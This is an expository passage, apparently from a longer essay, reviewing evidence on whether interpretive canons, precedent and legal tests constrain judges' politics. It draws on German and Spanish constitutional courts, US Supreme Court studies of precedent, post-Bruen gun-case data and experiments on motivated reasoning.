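Requiring a supermajority to appoint judges can lead parties to agree on moderates, but it can also lead them to accept each other's partisans in exchange. Germany's two-thirds rule may explain its weak partisan pattern, since it gives each side a veto over the other's extreme candidates. Spain also requires a supermajority for most of its constitutional judges, but Garoupa and colleagues describe how its two main parties share out the seats and each choose people who agree with them.

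Judges' later careers may also matter. A Spanish constitutional judge leaves after nine years and may then want a government post or a promotion that depends partly on the main parties. Most German justices retire or return to academia. German justices also share a reason to appear nonpartisan, because a simple majority in parliament could take away their power to choose cases. Engel suggests that the court's high public standing helps protect it from such changes, and that each justice contributes to this standing by not following a party line.

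Courts differ in how they select cases and assign judges, which makes all these comparisons harder. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear 71 of the 6,305 petitions it received in its 2016–17 term, and it is more likely to accept unclear cases. Spain's Constitutional Court must hear the disputes that politicians bring to it. In Canada, the chief justice decides which justices hear a case, and Alarie and Green found that left-of-centre chief justices tended to put more liberal colleagues on prominent cases. Two courts with equally political judges could therefore have very different dissent rates and ideological gaps.

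### A shared method

German judges share a vocabulary of four interpretive canons, which Ringe (2026) describes in *Classifying Interpretive Canons at the Sentence Level*. Lawyers usually trace the canons to the nineteenth-century jurist Friedrich Carl von Savigny and know them mainly in Karl Larenz's modern version. Grammatical interpretation is based on what the words mean in general usage or in the special usage of the statute. Systematic interpretation is based on the context and on how a provision fits with others. Historical interpretation is based on what the legislature intended. Objective-teleological interpretation is based on the structure of the subject the law regulates and the principles behind it, whatever the legislature intended.

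One of Ringe's examples is a case about postal workers in Bremen who worked for the joint administration of the American and British occupation zones after the Second World War. The Constitutional Court had to decide whether Bremen's law on leave covered them. The law applied to public services operating in Bremen, which is a grammatical argument for covering them. Legislators had also said they wanted it to cover all employees in the state, which is a historical argument for the same result.

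The canons supported the same result in this case, but Ringe's definitions include no rule for cases in which the canons conflict. Legal scholars also disagree about how to define the canons. Unlike textualism, the German canons admit legislative history. They also admit arguments from purpose, so in principle they leave a judge more material to choose from. Many constitutional cases also depend on proportionality, under which the court weighs a person's freedom against other people's freedom or the public good. Engel calls the resulting standards very malleable. If he is right, the method is too loose to explain by itself why party had so little effect on the merits.

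The canons might still constrain judges in combination with professional norms. Engel notes that German legal training teaches judges to keep their politics out of their decisions, and that colleagues would probably disapprove of an openly partisan justice. A judge who must justify a ruling in terms the whole profession accepts may find some results too embarrassing to defend, as Fiss would expect. But Larenz's book has also appeared in Spanish and Portuguese, and researchers have found party effects on the constitutional courts of Spain and Portugal. This is only weak evidence against the canons, because a translation does not show that judges there use them as German judges do.

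To separate the effects of method and institutions, researchers need one to change while the other stays the same. Portugal's 1997 reform changed the institutions, apparently without changing the method, and had no robust effect on the judges' votes. In the reshuffled chambers Engel studied, different justices sat together, but they used the same canons before and after, so his results cannot show how they would have decided with a different method.

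## Statistical evidence that precedent and legal rules matter

When the US Supreme Court announces a new legal test, the law changes while the justices and the institutions around them mostly stay the same. Political scientists have used such moments to test whether law of any kind changes justices' votes. They have also tracked whether justices who dissented from a major decision later accepted it. Precedents and legal tests are usually more specific than interpretive methods, so if justices ignore an earlier ruling on nearly the same question, a general commitment to original meaning is unlikely to restrain them.

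### Whether dissenters follow the decisions they opposed

Stare decisis is the norm that courts follow earlier decisions even when they would now decide otherwise. The Supreme Court can overrule its own precedents, as it did in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), when it overturned a 1935 precedent and upheld the president's power to remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission (Garrow 2026, *Courting No Favor*). But overrulings do not show how often stare decisis changes votes when a precedent stays in force.

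Most votes cannot show that precedent influenced a justice, because a justice who joined a decision and later follows it may still agree with it. In *Majority Rule or Minority Will*, Spaeth and Segal (1999) therefore studied justices who had disagreed with a precedent when the Court established it. They counted precedent as an influence only if it led a justice to a result she would not otherwise have reached.

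Suppose a justice dissents from a ruling that police must warn suspects of their rights before questioning them at a police station, and the Court later has to decide whether the rule also covers a suspect questioned at home. A vote for the suspect suggests that she has accepted the precedent, while a vote for the police suggests that she has kept to her original view. Spaeth and Segal found that justices who dissented from landmark decisions followed the precedent in later cases only 12% of the time, according to the summary by Bartels (2009) in *The Constraining Capacity of Legal Doctrine on the U.S. Supreme Court*. However, they found that precedent had a slight influence in the Court's least prominent cases.

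The 12% figure is hard to interpret because a later case rarely repeats the earlier one exactly. The dissenter in the example could accept that police must give warnings at the station and honestly think that a home is different. Bartels recounts critics' complaint that the test assumes a mechanical view of law in which a precedent determines the next result. The test also concentrates on the justices who opposed a precedent from the start, who are the least likely to follow it. The figure could therefore be too low. It could also be too high, because some of the 12% may have changed their minds or thought that the later case deserved a different result anyway.

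In 1996, Jack Knight and Lee Epstein replied to an earlier version of the study by arguing that justices observe a norm of respecting precedent. They pointed out that lawyers rely heavily on precedent in their briefs and that justices appeal to it in private discussions as well as in opinions. Such a norm can affect decisions without changing who wins. For instance, a justice who wants to overrule a case may settle for narrowing it because she expects other lawyers to object to overruling it. But justices also appeal to precedent when it supports what they already want, so frequent appeals are weak evidence that it changes their votes.

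### Jurisprudential regimes

In *Jurisprudential Regimes in Supreme Court Decision Making* (2002), Mark Richards and Herbert Kritzer proposed that some decisions establish which facts justices should consider in later cases and how closely they should examine a law. They call such a decision, or a set of related ones, a jurisprudential regime. Under this theory, a precedent can matter even if it never dictates a result, and Richards and Kritzer thought that researchers had been looking for the wrong kind of influence.

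Their follow-up study gives an example involving the First Amendment's Establishment Clause, which limits government support for religion. In *Lemon v. Kurtzman* (1971), the Court announced that a law satisfies the clause only if it has a secular purpose, its main effect neither advances nor inhibits religion, and it does not entangle government with religion excessively. Suppose a state pays for teaching in church schools and sends inspectors to check that the schools don't spend the money on religious lessons. If *Lemon* created a regime, the inspections should count against the programme more than they would have before 1971, because they entangle the state with the schools.

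Kritzer and Richards (2003), in *Jurisprudential Regimes and Supreme Court Decisionmaking*, used 760 votes from 1947 to 2000 to test whether *Lemon* changed how the justices voted. They recorded facts about each law, such as whether it required government monitoring, treated religions neutrally or continued a historical practice. They then estimated how much each fact influenced the votes before and after *Lemon*, holding the justices' Segal-Cover ideology scores constant. The influence of these facts changed in ways that largely fit the test set out in *Lemon*.

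Justices did not apply the *Lemon* test consistently. Scalia complained that the Court cited it "only when useful." Kritzer and Richards accept that *Lemon* did not determine results, but they claim that justices kept returning to its categories even when they disagreed about how to apply them.

In their original study, Richards and Kritzer examined free speech. They argued that two 1972 decisions, including *Grayned v. Rockford*, made the crucial question whether a law restricts speech because of its content. In 1993, the Court ruled unanimously against a school district that regulated content by refusing a religious group's films while letting community groups use its buildings. In 1981, it voted 5–4 to uphold a state fair's rule that anyone distributing literature had to stay at a fixed booth, which applied regardless of content.

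### Shuffling the cases

Richards and Kritzer relied on a Chow test, which checks whether two sets of weights, one for each period, fit the votes significantly better than one set. The standard version treats every vote as independent. In *Legal Constraints on Supreme Court Decision Making*, Lax and Rader (2010) objected that votes come in clusters. All nine justices in a case respond to the same facts, including facts the researcher did not record, and cases from the same term may also resemble each other. Nine votes in one case therefore provide less information than nine votes in nine different cases.

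They used a randomization test instead. Applied to a suspected regime, such a test works like this:

1. Measure how much better the model fits when the case facts can have different weights before and after the landmark decision.
2. Shuffle the labels "before" and "after" among the cases, keeping all the votes in each case together. To allow for similarities within a term, shuffle whole terms.
3. Measure the improvement in fit again, using the shuffled labels.
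4. Repeat the shuffling many times.
5. Count how often the shuffled labels give an improvement at least as large as the real one. If they often do, the apparent change could easily be chance.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. For simplicity, it compares the share of votes for the speaker rather than the weights of several facts. Suppose the Court decides three speech cases before a landmark and three after it. The speakers win 2, 3 and 7 of the nine votes in the earlier cases, and 6, 8 and 9 in the later ones. Their share of the votes rises from 44% to 85%. If all 54 votes were independent, a difference this large in either direction would arise by chance only about 0.2% of the time.

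There are 20 ways to label three of the six cases "after". Two of them give the cases labeled "after" at least 23 votes for the speaker, the actual number, and two others give an equally large difference in the opposite direction. The chance of a difference this large is therefore 4 in 20, or 20%, so the seemingly overwhelming evidence could easily be an accident of which cases came first.

Using this kind of test, Lax and Rader found little evidence that precedents affect voting. But a randomization test can miss a real effect when there are few cases. In the example, the test could not have produced a probability below 10%, even if the three later cases had all been more favourable to speakers than the three earlier ones.

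Kritzer and Richards (2010), in *Taking and testing jurisprudential regimes seriously*, repeated their analyses allowing for clustering and found support for only some of their original results. They added that they had never relied on the Chow test alone, because they also required the changes to make sense given what the landmark decision said. In two other areas of law, they had found statistically significant changes that made no legal sense and had not treated them as regimes. That was sensible, but those two findings also suggest that the original test could easily detect regimes that did not exist.

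*Endogenous Jurisprudential Regimes* (Pang et al. 2012) estimated when changes had occurred, rather than testing for a change at the date of a chosen landmark case. The results were consistent with regimes in Establishment Clause cases and administrative law, but gave little support to the proposed regimes in free speech and searches. The evidence for *Lemon* therefore held up better than the evidence for *Grayned*, the theory's original example. All these methods test for sudden changes, however, so they would tend to miss a doctrine that developed gradually, as Strauss says constitutional law usually does.

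### Whether a legal test narrows the ideological gap

A new regime could change every justice's votes and still leave liberals and conservatives as far apart as before. Bartels therefore asked whether ideology influenced votes less under some legal tests than under others, using Richards and Kritzer's data on 570 free speech cases from 1953 to 1998.

Since *Grayned*, the Court has applied strict scrutiny to most laws that regulate the content of speech. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. The Court applies intermediate scrutiny, which favors neither side, to rules about the time, place or manner of speech. Obscenity, commercial speech and some other categories receive less protection, so the government should usually win those cases. The table gives Bartels's estimates of how strongly justices' ideology influenced their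 votes. Higher numbers mean more influence.

| Type of regulation | Scrutiny since 1972 | Before *Grayned* | After *Grayned* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Based on content | Strict | 6.84 | 3.92 |
| Neutral about content | Intermediate | 4.43 | 6.60 |
| Less protected speech | Low | 5.59 | 5.58 |

Before *Grayned*, the effect of ideology did not differ to a statistically significant degree between any of the categories. Afterwards, ideology mattered significantly less for content-based laws than for the other two types. This is some of the best evidence that a legal rule can constrain ideology. Bartels's model allows for clustering by case and by year, so Lax and Rader's objection applies less strongly to it. He also got similar results with Segal-Cover scores, which are not based on votes.

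But the estimate for content-neutral laws before *Grayned* comes from only eight cases. The contrast between the two periods depends partly on that estimate, because the influence of ideology appears to have risen in content-neutral cases while it fell in content-based ones. William Rehnquist and Lewis Powell also joined the Court in January 1972, months before *Grayned*. And free speech became less of a liberal cause in these decades, as conservatives began to invoke it against limits on advertising and campaign spending. This could have brought liberal and conservative justices' votes in content-based cases closer together even if strict scrutiny did not constrain them.

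Ideology mattered about as much under low scrutiny, where the rules required justices to defer to the government, as it did where the rules contained no presumption either way. This was surprising, as Bartels had considered the possibility that any strong presumption would restrain justices, whichever side it favoured. If the same is true elsewhere, a method that requires judges to defer to legislatures may restrain them less than one that requires them to strike laws down.

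### Comparing justices with politicians

It is hard to tell from votes alone how much law, rather than policy preference, influenced the justices. If all nine vote to affirm, they may be following precedent or they may all prefer the result. In *The Constrained Court*, Bailey and Maltzman (2011) compared justices with presidents and members of Congress who had taken positions on the same cases. They treated the politicians' positions as evidence of policy preferences. If justices differ from politicians with similar views, and in the direction that precedent favours, law is a plausible reason.

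The idea extends the formula behind ideal points. In simplified form, it becomes:

Probability of a vote to reverse = Φ(α + βθ + γL)

As in Martin and Quinn's formula, θ is the justice's ideal point, and α and β describe the case. L is +1 if precedent favours reversing, −1 if it favours affirming, and 0 if it favours neither. The new term, γ, measures how strongly precedent influences that justice, and is zero for politicians. Lowering α makes reversal less attractive to everyone, so without the politicians, a lower α could account for the justices' shared tendency to affirm and hide the influence of precedent. The politicians' positions help determine α, so γ can capture the remaining difference.

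Suppose α is 0, β is 1 and precedent favours affirming. The table shows the chance that someone favours reversal, with γ set at 0.5 for every justice.

| Ideal point | Politician | Justice |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 16% | 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 31% |
| 1 | 84% | 69% |
| 2.5 | 99% | 98% |

Precedent has the same strength for all four justices, but it hardly changes the vote of the one with the most extreme view. This helps explain why Spaeth and Segal found little effect even though precedent could matter generally, since justices who dissent from landmark decisions often feel strongly about the issue. Precedent also barely constrains ideology in this example, since the gap between the justices at −1 and +1 is still 62 percentage points, compared with 68 for the politicians.

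Bailey and Maltzman studied three legal values: following precedent, deferring to Congress, and reading the First Amendment's protection of speech strictly. They found that legal doctrines influenced every justice since 1950, though to widely varying degrees. They attribute some of the variation to the justices' experiences before joining the Court. They also found that justices respond to changes in what Congress and the president want, which is a constraint but not a legal one.

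The comparison relies on politicians' statements reflecting their policy preferences. But a senator may take a position to please voters, or repeat a legal argument he believes. Politicians also choose which cases to comment on. If those who dislike a precedent speak up more often than those who are content with it, justices will appear more attached to precedent than politicians with the same views. Still, Bailey and Maltzman's results are hard to reconcile with the claim that law has no influence on justices.

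### Lower courts and unanimous decisions

Lower-court judges have to follow Supreme Court precedent, and a higher court can reverse them if they don't. They also dissent much less often than Supreme Court justices. *The Behavior of Federal Judges*, by Lee Epstein, William Landes and Richard Posner, uses a random sample of 1,025 published federal appeals court opinions from 1989 to 1991. The sample included only 80 dissenting opinions, a rate of less than 8%. According to Alarie and Green, about 60% of Supreme Court cases have a dissent.

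Even so, the Supreme Court is less divided than its best-known cases suggest. Since 1946, a single vote has decided 17% of its cases but 37% of its landmark decisions, according to figures from Peter Enns and Patrick Wohlfarth quoted in *Spatial analysis of U.S. Supreme Court 5-to-4 decisions* (2018). A study of famous cases, such as Stone's, will therefore find more division than a study of all cases.

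Judges can agree for reasons other than law, so unanimity is weaker evidence of legal constraint than it appears. Under the attitudinal model, a police search can be so intrusive that even the most conservative justice objects to it, and all nine then agree even if precedent has no influence on them. Appeals judges may also choose not to dissent when they disagree, because a dissent takes time to write and rarely changes the result. In the Ninth Circuit asylum cases, panels of three Democratic appointees were much more favourable to asylum seekers than panels of three Republican appointees. Many of those panels were presumably unanimous, but politics still seems to have affected who won.

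Experience can strengthen the influence of politics. Stobb and Kennedy, in *Judicial Specialization and Deference in Asylum Cases*, examined more than 4,000 appeals-court cases from 2002 to 2017. As judges heard more asylum cases, they became more willing to challenge the government's asylum decisions and to follow their own policy preferences. The effect was particularly strong on issues where the law required them to defer to the agency's expertise. This fits Duncan Kennedy's view that skill helps a judge find a way around an unwelcome rule. Brown, Epstein and Gulati (2024) found in *If Roe Had to Go . . . So Must Bruen* that lower courts have also divided along party lines in gun cases since 2022.

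### Which disputes reach a court

Law may have its largest effect on disputes that no judge decides. If lawyers for an employer and a worker both know that the worker would win, the employer has little reason to pay for a trial. Parties are more likely to go to trial when each side thinks it could win, and the loser is more likely to appeal when the law is unclear. The Supreme Court then chooses a small share of the remaining cases. Kritzer and Richards argue that this process leaves the Court mainly with cases that precedent and plain meaning cannot settle.

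Suppose employers and workers have 1,000 disputes under the same statute. In 900 of them the law is clear, and every judge would decide them the same way, half for the employer and half for the worker. In the other 100 the law is unclear, and conservative judges would rule for the employer 80% of the time and liberal judges 20% of the time. Most of the clear disputes settle, so the lower courts hear 40 of them and 60 of the unclear ones. The Supreme Court takes ten of the unclear cases.

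| Disputes | Clear | Unclear | Conservatives rule for employer | Liberals rule for employer | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All disputes | 900 | 100 | 53% | 47% | 6 |
| Heard by lower courts | 40 | 60 | 68% | 32% | 36 |
| Heard by the Supreme Court | 0 | 10 | 80% | 20% | 60 |

The judges follow the same rule in every row, and only the mix of cases changes. Ideology produces a 60-point gap in the Supreme Court's cases but only a 6-point gap in disputes under the statute generally, so a researcher who generalized from the Supreme Court alone would overestimate ideology's effect.

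However, case selection is not a defense of Scalia's promise, because he offered originalism as a restraint on the Supreme Court in the kind of cases it hears. Those ten decisions may also determine the outcomes of hundreds of later disputes.

Selection also complicates before-and-after comparisons. When the Court replaces a familiar test, lawyers become less sure who will win, and people bring cases that they would previously have settled or never started. In the example, if 200 formerly clear disputes became unclear, the gap across all 1,000 would rise from 6 points to 18 even though no judge had become more ideological. If the gap shrank again as courts answered the new questions, the increase would have been a temporary effect of changing the law, but if it lasted, the new test probably leaves judges more room to disagree.

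## A change of method in US gun cases

In *New York State Rifle & Pistol Association v. Bruen* (2022), the Supreme Court told lower courts to assess gun laws by looking to history instead of applying means-end scrutiny. The judges did not choose the change, and it applied to all of them on the same day, so researchers can compare their votes before and after it. Supporters of the historical approach had predicted that it would leave less room for politics. The Trace, a news organization that covers gun violence, recounts that Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals judge, argued in 2011 that such a test would be "much less subjective". Clarence Thomas, who wrote the *Bruen* opinion, called it "more administrable".

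### The two tests

In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Court held by 5–4 that the Second Amendment gives individuals a right to keep and bear arms, but it did not say how judges should test gun laws. The appeals courts settled on a two-step test, in which a judge asked whether the amendment covered the conduct and, if it did, applied means-end scrutiny. New York, for example, gave permits to carry a concealed handgun in public only to people with a special need for self-defence, and the lower courts upheld the rule as substantially related to an important public interest. In *Bruen*, the Court struck down New York's rule by 6–3 and replaced the two steps with a history-and-tradition test. Under this test, the amendment presumptively protects any conduct its text covers. The government must then show that its law is "consistent with this Nation's historical tradition of firearm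 regulation", and judges may not consider how much the law helps public safety today.

The new test leaves judges with choices like those in the Michigan bartender case. They must decide which period's laws matter, how many old laws make a tradition, and how closely an old law must resemble the modern one. Brown and colleagues point out that Thomas dismissed New York's historical examples, some as too old, some as too new, and others as too different or too unusual. Amy Coney Barrett joined his opinion but noted that the Court had not decided whether to look to 1791, when the states ratified the Second Amendment, or 1868, when they ratified the Fourteenth.

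If the test constrains ideology and does not merely affect outcomes, the gap between Republican and Democratic appointees should have narrowed after 2022.

### Votes in three periods

Brown and colleagues collected gun-rights decisions by federal district and appeals courts from 2000 to 2023. They searched legal databases for the term "Second Amendment" and for citations to four leading cases, then kept the decisions that the database Lexis classed as "reported". They left out decisions by full appeals courts and by magistrate judges, who have no appointing president. For each case they recorded whether the gun claim succeeded and each judge's vote, gender and appointing president. Their coding of outcomes almost always matched other researchers' coding.

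After *Heller*, judges of both parties became significantly more likely to support gun claims. After *Bruen*, support rose by another 10 percentage points among Republican appointees and 4 among Democratic appointees. Male judges' support rose from 6% to 21% after *Heller* and by another 11 points after *Bruen*, while female judges' support rose from 0% to 15% after *Heller* and did not change significantly after *Bruen*. Democratic presidents have appointed a larger share of women, so the differences by party and gender partly overlap.

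Brown, Epstein and Gulati (2024), in *The Constraining Effect of "History and Tradition"*, conclude from these data that the switch did not constrain judges but coincided with an increase in their discretion. In *Guns, Judges, and Trump*, an essay they call preliminary, Brown, Epstein and Gulati (2025) find that Donald Trump's appointees accounted for much of the difference between the parties. They think Trump, the first Republican president to appoint judges after *Heller*, probably chose them partly for their views on guns. They also suggest that some younger judges were trying to win promotion.

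Axios' *Your gun rights depend on which judge you get* reports quite different figures from the same team. According to the article, Republican appointees now side with gun claims in 14% of decisions and Democratic appointees in 8%, a gap of six points, while the figure for Trump's appointees under 55 is 61%. The first two figures come from a wider sample that includes unreported decisions, while the 61% covers only reported ones. Federal courts issued 865 gun-rights decisions in 2023, and many were presumably routine rulings against criminal defendants, on which judges of both parties agree. A ruling that strikes down a law is more likely to have a long opinion and appear in the published reports, so the reported sample may exaggerate the division between the parties' appointees.

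### Two other counts

Ruben, Smart and Rowhani-Rahbar (2024), in *One Year Post-Bruen*, counted challenges to gun laws, not judges' votes. They found 464 challenges in state and federal courts in the first year after *Bruen*, of which 21% succeeded at least in part. Among federal district judges, Republican appointees granted 33% of challenges and Democratic appointees granted 2%.

Two lawsuits account for much of that gap. After *Bruen*, New York banned guns in twenty categories of places, and New Jersey passed a similar law. Gun owners challenged the laws provision by provision, which produced 80 of the 261 challenges that Republican appointees heard. The judges in the two lawsuits, both George W. Bush appointees, granted 61 of the 80. Without these lawsuits, the Republican rate falls to 14%. After adjusting for the kind of case and law, Ruben and colleagues found that Republican appointees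 were 1.8 times as likely as Democratic appointees to grant a challenge. Leaving out either lawsuit made little difference to that analysis.

The Trace examined more than 1,600 rulings from roughly the first two years and separated civil lawsuits from criminal cases.

| Count | Republican appointees | Democratic appointees |
|---|---|---|
| Ruben and colleagues, district judges | 33% | 2% |
| The same, without the two lawsuits | 14% | 2% |
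| The Trace, civil lawsuits | 48% | 13% |
| The Trace, criminal cases | 3% | 6% |
| Axios, wider sample | 14% | 8% |

In criminal cases, Democratic appointees were more likely than Republican appointees to support the gun claim, though two Illinois judges issued 17 of the Democratic appointees' 30 rulings for defendants. Some Democratic appointees may have cared more about the defendant than about guns. A sample that mixes civil and criminal cases will therefore show a smaller party gap than one limited to civil lawsuits.

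### Whether the new test widened the gap

*Bruen* affected outcomes. The earlier study that Ruben and colleagues used for comparison found no successful challenges to assault weapons bans or age limits before the decision. In the year after it, two of six challenges to assault weapons bans and three of five challenges to age limits succeeded. It is harder to show that *Bruen* also widened the partisan gap between judges.

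Brown and colleagues report the increases of ten and four points but do not test the difference between them. In an invented example, each party's appointees cast 300 votes before *Bruen* and 150 after it, and support rises from 20% to 30% among Republican appointees and from 12% to 16% among Democratic appointees. The first increase is statistically significant and the second is not, but that does not show that only Republican appointees responded. If the two groups had really responded equally, chance alone would produce a difference of six points or more between the increases about 29% of the time. Lax and Rader's objection about clustered votes applies to this calculation too.

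The gap also began to grow before *Bruen*. Ruben and colleagues report that Adam Samaha and Roy Germano found no significant ideological divide in civil gun cases in the federal appeals courts from 2008 to early 2016, but estimated a 21-point gap between Republican and Democratic appointees in cases from 2016 to 2018. The courts used means-end scrutiny throughout. Brown and colleagues treat 2008 to 2022 as one period, which averages the years before the divide with the years after it. A divide that opened around 2016 and then stayed the same size would therefore appear to have grown after *Bruen*.

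New judges could have widened the gap further. Suppose Trump's appointees support 35% of gun claims under either test, and other Republican appointees support 15%. If Trump's appointees cast a fifth of Republican appointees' votes before *Bruen* and half of them afterwards, support among Republican appointees rises from 19% to 25% even if no judge votes differently. In Ruben and colleagues' data, excluding the New York and New Jersey lawsuits, Trump's district court appointees granted 21% of challenges and George W. Bush's granted 6%. That fits this explanation, but The Trace found that Bush's appointees issued 48% of the rulings against gun laws in civil lawsuits and Trump's issued 29%. Comparing the same judges before and after 2022 would help separate the effect of the test from the effect of appointments.

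The mix of cases also changed. Challenges to bans on guns in particular places rose from 4% of the total after *Heller* to 17% after *Bruen*, and they were the most likely to succeed. Nor were cases spread randomly among judges. Republican appointees decided 116 of the 134 civil challenges in Ruben and colleagues' district court data. Plaintiffs can often choose where to sue, and Ruben and colleagues suggest that some chose courts in Texas and neighbouring states because they expected sympathetic judges. Still, the mix of cases doesn't seem to explain the whole gap between Republican and Democratic appointees. Without the two big lawsuits, Republican appointees granted 14 of 36 civil challenges (39%) and Democratic appointees granted 2 of 18 (11%).

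Finally, courts may disagree partly because the test is new. Ruben and colleagues sorted the challenges into narrow types of law, and courts reached conflicting results on 25 of the 44 types challenged at least twice. The most frequently challenged type, the ban on gun possession by people with felony convictions, survived 155 of 156 challenges. But *Heller* had described such bans as presumptively lawful, so courts may have agreed more because of precedent than because of history, as Strauss would expect.

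None of the studies found Republican and Democratic appointees moving closer together, which is good reason to reject Kavanaugh's prediction for the first two years. It is plausible that the historical test itself pushed them further apart, but this is less certain because the appointments, the cases and the test all changed within a few years of each other.

### The Supreme Court applies its own test

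*United States v. Rahimi* (2024) concerned a federal law that disarms people under domestic violence restraining orders. Every court that considered the law before *Bruen* had upheld it. After *Bruen*, the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck it down because it found no close enough historical match. The result depended on how broadly judges defined a match, since the founding era had no gun laws about domestic violence but several against armed people who threatened others. The Supreme Court took the broader view and upheld the law 8–1. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that a modern law need not copy an old one as long as it fits the principles behind the historical laws.

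The vote is some evidence of restraint, since five conservative justices who had joined *Bruen* upheld a gun law. But a judge who considered the law good policy would have voted the same way, and many conservatives want to disarm violent partners. Thomas, who had written the *Bruen* test, was the only dissenter. His disagreement with the other five over how to apply it, only two years later, shows that the method leaves a good deal open to interpretation, though the disagreement did not follow party lines.

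Ketanji Brown Jackson, who voted with the majority in *Rahimi*, wrote that lower courts saw "little method to Bruen's madness". Brown and colleagues think *Rahimi* removed some of the sharpest concerns about *Bruen* but kept a test that gives judges wide discretion. Larry Alan Burns, a retired judge appointed by George W. Bush, told The Trace that judges would disagree about which principle lies behind an old law. *Rahimi* did settle the question of restraining orders, on which lower courts had split seven to three in the year after *Bruen*.

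The Court decided two more gun cases in June 2026. In *United States v. Hemani*, it ruled unanimously for a Texas man whom the government had prosecuted for owning a gun while using marijuana. Quinn (2026) reports in *Supreme Court sides with Texas man who challenged law barring drug users* that the ruling was narrow, leaving in place the bans for felons and not addressing people who are addicted or currently intoxicated. The liberal justices' votes for a gun owner are some evidence that the test constrains judges, but sympathy for a criminal defendant whose offence involved marijuana could also explain them. Somin (2026), in *Supreme Court Rules Government Cannot Bar Marijuana Users From Owning Guns*, notes that the case produced three concurring opinions.

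A week later, in *Wolford v. Lopez*, the Court divided 6–3, as it had in *Bruen*. Hawaii had barred people from carrying guns onto private property, including shops and restaurants, without the owner's consent. According to Roll Call's *Supreme Court invalidates Hawaii gun possession law* (2026), the majority held that a colonial-era ban on hunting on private land could not justify the modern rule. Four years after *Bruen*, the justices were still deciding how similar an old law must be to a modern one to justify it.

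### A vote that crossed party lines

In July 2026 the full Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New Jersey, ruled 10–5 against the state's restrictions on semiautomatic rifles and on magazines holding more than ten rounds. *Third Circuit gun ruling crossed party lines in 10–5 vote* (Wildstein 2026) lists how each judge voted. Arianna Freeman, a Biden appointee, wrote the majority opinion, and another Biden appointee joined it with some qualifications. D. Brooks Smith, a George W. Bush appointee, dissented. Freeman and Smith had also sat on the three-judge panel that first heard the case. If the panel had decided the case, the state would probably have won 2–1, with Smith voting to uphold the restrictions and Freeman dissenting.

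These votes show that party does not settle every gun case. But eight of the nine Republican appointees voted against New Jersey, compared with two of the six Democratic appointees, a gap of 56 percentage points. Politicians also behaved as if appointments mattered. Wildstein reports that Republican leaders in the Senate moved one nominee ahead of others so that she could join the court before the argument, which took place six days after her confirmation.

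The ruling also suggests that the law is unsettled. In 2024, The Trace found that nearly every court had upheld magazine limits, and that Trump and Reagan appointees were among the judges who did so. All fifteen Third Circuit judges agreed to suspend their decision while New Jersey asks the Supreme Court to review it. On 2 December 2026, the Supreme Court heard challenges to bans on AR-15s and similar rifles in Connecticut and Cook County, Illinois, and the justices appeared closely divided, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court appears closely split over constitutionality of AR-15 bans* (2026).

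### Replies from originalists

Some originalists answer that *Bruen* is a poor example of their method. One Tennessee judge pointed out that the gun laws that existed in 1791 were not the only ones that people then thought the Constitution allowed. A legislature may leave something unregulated because it sees no need for a law. Michael McConnell, a conservative scholar and former judge, accepts the result in *Bruen* but says that the decision "is not right under its own principles". Randy Barnett and Lawrence Solum set out five possible readings of *Bruen*'s appeals to historical tradition and defend the one that fits best with originalism. William Baude and Robert Leider also reconstruct what they think the Court was trying to say.

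If they are right, the studies test one historical rule and not originalism in general. Judges who looked for the original scope of the right, instead of matching old statutes to new ones, might agree more often. No court has tried this on a large scale, so there is no evidence either way. The reply is also a problem for anyone who promotes originalism as a restraint. The Supreme Court's own originalists chose the *Bruen* test, and trial judges without historical training had to apply it to a record that historians say the Court itself misread. Even Barnett, writing with Nelson Lund, another defender of gun rights, conceded in 2023 that the test was "proving to be manipulable in the lower courts".

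A defender of the historical test can also question whether means-end scrutiny produced the earlier agreement. About 85% of civil challenges and 94% of criminal ones failed after *Heller*, so judges of both parties may have agreed because they were all deferring to legislatures. Someone who thinks the amendment protects much more than those judges allowed will regard their agreement as a shared mistake. This is a fair objection to treating the old test as better law, but it does not support the claim that history leaves judges less discretion. The 21-point gap of 2016 to 2018 also suggests that deference was already breaking down before the Court replaced the test.

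## Experiments on judges, law students and the public

The main difficulty with the gun studies is that several things changed at once. Experimenters avoid this by writing the case themselves. They give all participants the same facts and law except for one detail, and randomly assign who sees which version. If the groups' decisions differ by more than chance would explain, the detail caused the difference.

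Courts never hear two cases that are identical except for the politics of the people involved, but researchers can create them. The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group at Yale, did so with a video of a protest. Everyone watched the same footage and reported whether the protesters had threatened people or blocked their way, both of which a law prohibited. The researchers told half the viewers that the protesters opposed abortion and were outside a clinic, and told the rest that they opposed the US military's "don't ask, don't tell" policy on gay service members and were outside a recruitment centre. What people saw in the video depended on which cause they thought the protesters supported and on their own values.

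### Reasoning towards a wanted result

The viewers were presumably not lying. The usual explanation is motivated reasoning. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, from directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer. In Kunda's account, people with a directional goal can believe the conclusion they want only if they have reasons that seem good enough to justify it. An interpretive method could therefore restrain a judge who has a favourite outcome, by leaving her without respectable reasons for it. It would restrain her much less in cases where it supplies respectable reasons for both sides.

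In *Do a Law's Policy Implications Affect Beliefs About Its Constitutionality?*, Furgeson, Babcock and Shane (2008) tested whether wanting a particular outcome affects constitutional reasoning by asking law students whether a hypothetical law was constitutional. Everyone received the same legal evidence, but the law raised taxes in one version and cut them in another. Although the students had an incentive to choose the ruling that the evidence best supported, liberals were more likely to strike down the law when it cut taxes, and conservatives were more likely to strike it down when it raised them. Changing the law's effect on taxes also affected students who believed that their policy preferences had no influence on their decisions, so a judge's sincere statement that she followed the law is weak evidence that she did.

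Braman and Nelson (2007), in *Mechanism of Motivated Reasoning?*, proposed that preferences enter legal reasoning by affecting how similar a precedent seems to the new case. For example, suppose a club that excludes gay members cites a decision that let the organizers of a parade exclude a gay group. A judge who sympathizes with the club may notice that both are private associations, while one who doesn't may notice that a parade expresses a message and a club is mainly social. Braman and Nelson expected the most bias when cases are moderately similar, because preferences have less room to affect how a judge sees a precedent that is nearly identical or clearly unrelated.

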